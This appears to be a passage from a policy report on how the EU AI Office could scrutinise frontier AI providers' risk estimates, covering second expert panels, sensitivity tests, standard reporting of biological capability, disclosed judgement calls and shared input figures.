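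Registration would not stop a provider from choosing optimistic experts. A second panel chosen by someone else would help, but one for every model would be expensive and slow. The test of how the total changes can show when a second panel is worth the cost. With Panel B's 10 groups, expected damage reaches EUR 20 million at a success rate of 0.8%. If the provider's experts consider 0.8% plausible, as Panel A's certainly would, the AI Office has good reason to ask for another panel. If damage would reach that level only at a success rate of 80%, the AI Office has little reason to pay for one.

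To make providers' reports easier to compare, GovAI recommends a standard format for reporting how much a model helps with biological tasks. It also recommends that providers assess trusted access programmes, which give selected customers abilities that ordinary users don't get. A provider whose estimate covers only the public version could leave out the version that matters most. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* (Sudarshan and Righetti, 2026) reports that there is no agreed way to judge how well safeguards work or to compare them across models. An estimate that assumes filters stop 90% of misuse is therefore hard to compare with another company's, even if both use the same reporting format.

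Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, wants the AI Office to publish a list of the points at which providers make judgements that science alone can't settle. Providers would have to explain their choice at each point, but the list would not dictate it. In one of her examples, OpenAI counted refusals as successes when it tested GPT-6 Astra, assuming that the model could have done the task. The choice was cautious because it risks overstating what the model can do. OpenAI disclosed it, but the company's report did not identify it as a choice between two kinds of error.

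For expert panels, such a list could include the event, the time span, the experts, the wording of the questions and the summary figure. The AI Office could then see, for example, that four companies reported the mean and a fifth the median. It would still need to decide which is acceptable, because a provider can explain a bad choice clearly.

Some inputs should not vary between providers. The number of ransomware groups active without AI, how often they attack and what a successful attack costs are the same whichever company's model is under review. The AI Office could commission one estimate of each and require providers to use it or justify a different figure. Providers would then estimate only how their own model changes these figures. This would give them less room to skew the inputs, though a mistake in the common figures would affect every provider's estimate.

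The AI Office has started to buy outside expertise, at least on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. SecureBio (2026) announced in February that it had joined a consortium, led by the research organisation FAR.AI, that the AI Office had chosen to monitor these threats. SecureBio's task is to develop tests of biological capabilities, and the announcement does not mention expert panels. The consortium also includes GovAI and SaferAI, which know the subject well and could probably run a panel. But a provider may have used SaferAI's own method to produce its estimate. If SaferAI then checked that estimate with the same method, any flaw in the method could affect both figures, so their agreement would be weak evidence that either was right.
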